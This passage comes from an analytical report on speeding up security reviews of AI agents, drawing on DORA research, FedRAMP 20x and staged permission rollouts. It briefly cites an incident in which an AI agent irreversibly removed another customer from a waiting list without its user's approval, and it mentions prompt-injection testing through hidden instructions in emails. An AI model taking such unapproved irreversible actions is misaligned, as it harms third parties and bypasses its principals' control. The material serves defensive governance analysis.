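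Six days is probably too low, because the low-risk projects are likely to be the quick ones. If they take 1.5 days each to review and the others take 4.5, removing the low-risk half frees only a quarter of the team's working time, and the remaining projects take about 16 days.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations about AI. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some of the organisations still use review processes designed for six-month IT programmes, even for work that takes days. When a two-week experiment must wait a month to be approved, some teams stop asking for approval. AWS sells AI services, so it gains from faster approvals.

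One of the executives, Rafael Cavalcanti of the Brazilian bank Bradesco, built a tree that classifies AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination has a risk level and a set of controls. The retailer's email agent would use personal data and run live, so it would presumably get a strict review, while a tool that summarises public product reviews overnight would not. Markovic doesn't give review times from before and after Bradesco introduced the tree, so it is unclear how much time it saved.

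The main danger is that a risky project is sorted into the low-risk group. If the sorting is wrong for 5% of the 4.75 projects that skip review each month, about three risky systems a year will go live without a review. The team could fully review a random tenth of the low-risk projects, which in the simple model adds only about half a day to the average time. This would catch few of the risky systems, but it would show over time how often the sorting fails.

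A project can also become riskier after it has been sorted. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours is harmless until a developer connects it to the order database. The company therefore has to sort projects again whenever they get new data or permissions, and it relies on developers to report these changes.

### Outside approval in ordinary software

The best-known research on approvals and speed concerns ordinary software. DORA surveys people who build and run software and groups them by delivery performance, including how often they release changes, how long a change takes, and how often changes fail. Its *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents whose significant changes needed formal approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

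Formal approval delays releases, and DORA found no evidence that it reduces failed changes. Its data supported the idea that extra approvals can increase failures. When each release takes longer to approve, teams release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes an earlier book by DORA's researchers, which called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

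That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so poor performance may have caused some of the approvals. Waiting for a board also lengthens the time a change takes, which is one of the measures of performance, so part of the 2.6 is close to automatic. In the report's abstract, Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) cite data from over 31,000 professionals, but that total covers six years of surveys, and DORA created its measures of formal and lightweight approval only for the last one. Google also sells cloud tools for the automated delivery that DORA recommends.

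The same report also found that respondents who knew the steps of their approval process and were confident of a timely answer were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. A company could make its process clearer without removing any checks, for example by publishing what reviewers will ask for and how long they usually take.

DORA also links early attention to security with better results. Its guide to security cites a 2016 survey in which high-performing teams spent 50% less time fixing security problems than low-performing ones. The guide recommends that security staff review projects at the design stage, give developers approved components and include security tests in automated testing.

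The effect of these practices seems to depend on a team's other habits. DORA (2022) found that controls on the software supply chain improved delivery only where teams had firmly established continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of software as developers change it. A company that adds security tests to a disorganised process may therefore gain little speed.

### What carries over to agents

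DORA's findings apply most directly to an agent that is already in production. The agent's developers make many small changes, such as rewording an instruction or correcting a date format. Sending each one to a committee would probably cause the same delays and large batches of changes as in ordinary software.

The first launch of an agent differs from an ordinary software change. DORA's measure of failed changes mostly covers failures that somebody notices and has to repair, such as an outage, so it might never include an agent that leaks addresses unnoticed. Developers can also usually reverse a bad software change, but they can't reverse a data leak.

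DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. A colleague who knows the refund tool well may know little about prompt injection, and automated tests are less conclusive for agents than for ordinary software. But DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also warns against treating all changes equally and recommends flagging high-risk ones early for closer review. The first launch of an agent that pays refunds would surely count as high-risk.

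The same guide suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval. A company could do this for AI projects by recording when a team asks for a review, when a reviewer starts work and when the decision comes. If a 60-day review includes 57 days of waiting, cutting tests would be a poor way to speed it up.

### Automated tests at every change

Automated tests can run as soon as a developer changes an agent, so the change does not have to wait for a reviewer. Check Point, a security company that sells red teaming, compares a business with many AI systems to the owner of a constantly changing fleet of vehicles. Specialists cannot retest hundreds of systems by hand after every change.

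Check Point also recommends changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. The retailer could send its agent the same hidden instructions in English and in Hindi, for instance, because an agent's defences may work better in one language than in another. If a developer has changed only the agent's own instructions since the last run, that change probably caused any worse result.

Automated tests can also create delays because an agent's answers vary. Suppose the retailer runs its 500 stored emails after every change, and for each email there is a 0.2% chance that the test wrongly marks the agent's answer as a failure. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63%. If every email must pass, the test will block most harmless changes until somebody investigates. The retailer could tolerate a few odd replies but still stop any change after which the agent sends money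 or data to the wrong person.

The opposite danger is that everything passes and people stop looking for flaws. A stored collection of attacks contains only those that somebody has already thought of, and developers who see it every day will learn to pass it. Check Point accepts that human expertise is still essential. Automating routine checks gives specialists more time to devise new attacks, but a company that replaces its specialists with automation will save time by testing less.

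### Approving shared parts once

Many of a company's agents need the same things, such as a login system, activity logs and a way to look up orders. The security team can approve these once as a shared platform and then review only what each new agent adds. If this halves the work in an average review, the team's capacity doubles to 20 reviews a month. With 9.5 requests arriving each month, the average time then falls to about three days.

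A good platform may help for other reasons too. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) attributes the greatest returns on AI to the surrounding organisation, including the quality of its internal platform. That finding is about developers who use AI to write software, so it only indirectly supports a shared platform for agents.

A flaw in a shared platform affects every agent built on it. Combining approved parts can also create a risk that none of them has alone, for example when one tool lets an agent read orders and another lets it send emails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that security risks in agents often come from interactions between components, so analysing each component separately is not enough. Reviewers therefore have to check new combinations as well as new parts.

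A buyer can save time in a similar way by relying on a supplier's test results. This works best for the parts every customer shares, such as the supplier's data centres and the model itself. But the supplier benefits from a favourable report, which is why some of the certificates described earlier are such weak evidence of security.

### FedRAMP before and after its redesign

FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services, assesses a service once, and each agency that wants the service can then rely on that assessment when making its own decision. FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new cases of such reuse in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

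At the start of that year, FedRAMP itself was a bottleneck. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 authorisations in the year. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken almost 22 months, even with no new applications.

FedRAMP cleared its review backlog within the year. It moved nearly all of its staff to the backlog, which added reviewers. Its board also allowed reviewers to concentrate on giving agencies the information they needed to judge risks, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk", which probably reduced the work in each review.

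In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route to authorisation. On the traditional route, suppliers describe their security at length in writing. Under 20x, they use automated checks to show that they meet a set of security indicators, and they do not need an agency sponsor.

| | Traditional route, October 2024 | Traditional route, year to September 2025 | First 20x pilot, April to September 2025 |
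|---|---|---|---|
| Time for final review | over a year | under 30 days by the end | not reported |
| Services authorised | just over 350 in 13 years | 131 | 13 |
| Services waiting | nearly 90 | backlog cleared | 13 of 26 |

The 30 days cover only FedRAMP's own final review, not the time a supplier spends preparing, finding a sponsor and going through an outside assessment. A new supplier on the traditional route had expected the whole process to take two to three years.

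GSA has credited the FedRAMP 20x programme with more of the improvement in authorisation speed than the figures support. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that authorisation had taken about five weeks since the launch of 20x, compared with over a year before. But GSA (2025) reported 114 authorisations in the fiscal year by July and only four services authorised through 20x. Most of the early gain must therefore have come from clearing the old queue.

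The new route soon had its own queue. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says that 26 complete applications arrived in less than three months and that reviewers finished only half of them during the pilot because demand was unexpectedly high. A government shutdown then stopped meetings with suppliers for six weeks. The simple queue model does not account for the rise in demand because it treats arrivals as fixed, whereas an easier review attracts applicants who would previously have stayed away.

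FedRAMP (2026) admitted fewer suppliers to its second pilot than to its first. The second pilot began on 18 November 2025 and received 14 qualifying applications, and its first authorisations came more than 15 weeks later, on 6 March 2026. Reviews went faster when suppliers sent evidence in a consistent format that software could read and defined in advance what would count as a failed check. A company could easily ask its own project teams to do the same.

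### Priority for AI services

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that 20x would prioritise conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within the government and able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months.

Giving some projects priority does not add capacity. In the example with 9.5 arrivals a month, if half of the projects go to the front of the queue, their average time falls from 60 days to about eight, but the average for the others rises to nearly four months. The average for all projects is still 60 days. Priority is worthwhile if a delay does more harm to AI services than to the products waiting behind them, which may well be true when models go out of date so quickly.

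Bennet (2026) reports in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that the 20x rules became final in June 2026. FedRAMP had hoped to open 20x to the public by March. The first entry-level certification came in August, over 17 months after GSA announced 20x, so a redesign meant to save time can itself take a long time to put in place.

AI companies were among the first to benefit from FedRAMP 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government had obtained pilot certifications by November. The AI search company Perplexity had the first full certification at the most commonly used level. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. Even so, 20x had produced only about 34 certifications in total, far fewer than the traditional route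 produced in the 2025 fiscal year alone. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot-certified services widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show this.

### What FedRAMP may have lost

The most serious criticism of FedRAMP concerns its traditional route. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) investigated the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. In late 2024 reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had not documented the system properly. FedRAMP authorised the product anyway, after years of concerns.

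Dudley and Burke also point to a possible conflict of interest, because the company that sells a cloud service hires and pays the outside firms that vet it. The case shows that a slow review is not necessarily thorough. It also casts doubt on the assumption that FedRAMP gave up a high standard when it became faster, though it does not show that the new standard is better.

FedRAMP believes that 20x improves security because automated checks show a service's condition almost in real time, while the old assessments were annual. But according to its account of the second pilot, assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. A supplier could pass many automated checks that reveal little about how an attacker would get in.

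The available figures count only authorisations and days, so they cannot show whether faster approval let more weaknesses through. A fair test would compare the breaches and serious flaws later found in similar services approved under each system. FedRAMP also changed its staffing, standards and methods at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

FedRAMP's experience is the closest available thing to a before-and-after comparison, and it shows that an organisation can cut a year-long final review to weeks. It is less informative about AI agents, because FedRAMP assesses the security of a cloud service and not what an agency builds with it. An agency that connects ChatGPT to its own records still has to find out whether a malicious email could make ChatGPT disclose them.

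### Widening permissions in stages

A staged release reaches production sooner because the first review has less to cover. The retailer could launch an agent that only drafts replies, let it issue refunds of up to £10 after a month, and later raise the limit to £30. The AWS interviewers recommend starting with human approval, treating the agent's early period "like probation for a new hire", and keeping the option to reduce its autonomy again.

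Each new stage needs another decision, which adds to the reviewers' work. If eight projects a month each come back twice, the team receives 24 requests instead of eight. It can keep up only if reviews take less than a day and a quarter on average. Otherwise the agents will reach production quickly but wait for approval before they can do useful work. The retailer can reduce this problem by agreeing at the start which results would justify the next stage.

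Early stages can also give false reassurance, because an attacker has little reason to target an agent that cannot yet pay out money. And some actions are hard to introduce gradually because a single mistake is permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident in August in which an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

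Staged release is also the main official advice. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the six agencies' guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and continuously evaluating the agent to decide when to expand or withdraw them. They also suggest that organisations first consider other solutions for repetitive work, such as dropping a low-value process.

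Critics of rapid adoption can fairly cite this guidance, which asks organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This is a reason to widen an agent's permissions slowly even after it has passed its tests.

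The guidance gives less support to long reviews before launch. It sets no minimum review time, and it favours starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. A company that sorts its projects by risk could approve such tasks within days. The British agency that helped write the guidance also says, in a comment republished by New Business, that it encourages "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption". Of the four measures of speed, the guidance clearly slows the growth of permissions and autonomy, but it need not lengthen the time to production for a simple agent.

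For the retailer's email agent, the advice is more restrictive. The agent reads customers' addresses and handles their money, so it is doubtful whether its work counts as low-risk and non-sensitive. A company that followed the guidance strictly might limit the agent to general questions about deliveries and returns, however well it performed. The agencies do not say when evaluation methods will be mature enough to allow wider use, or how a company would know.
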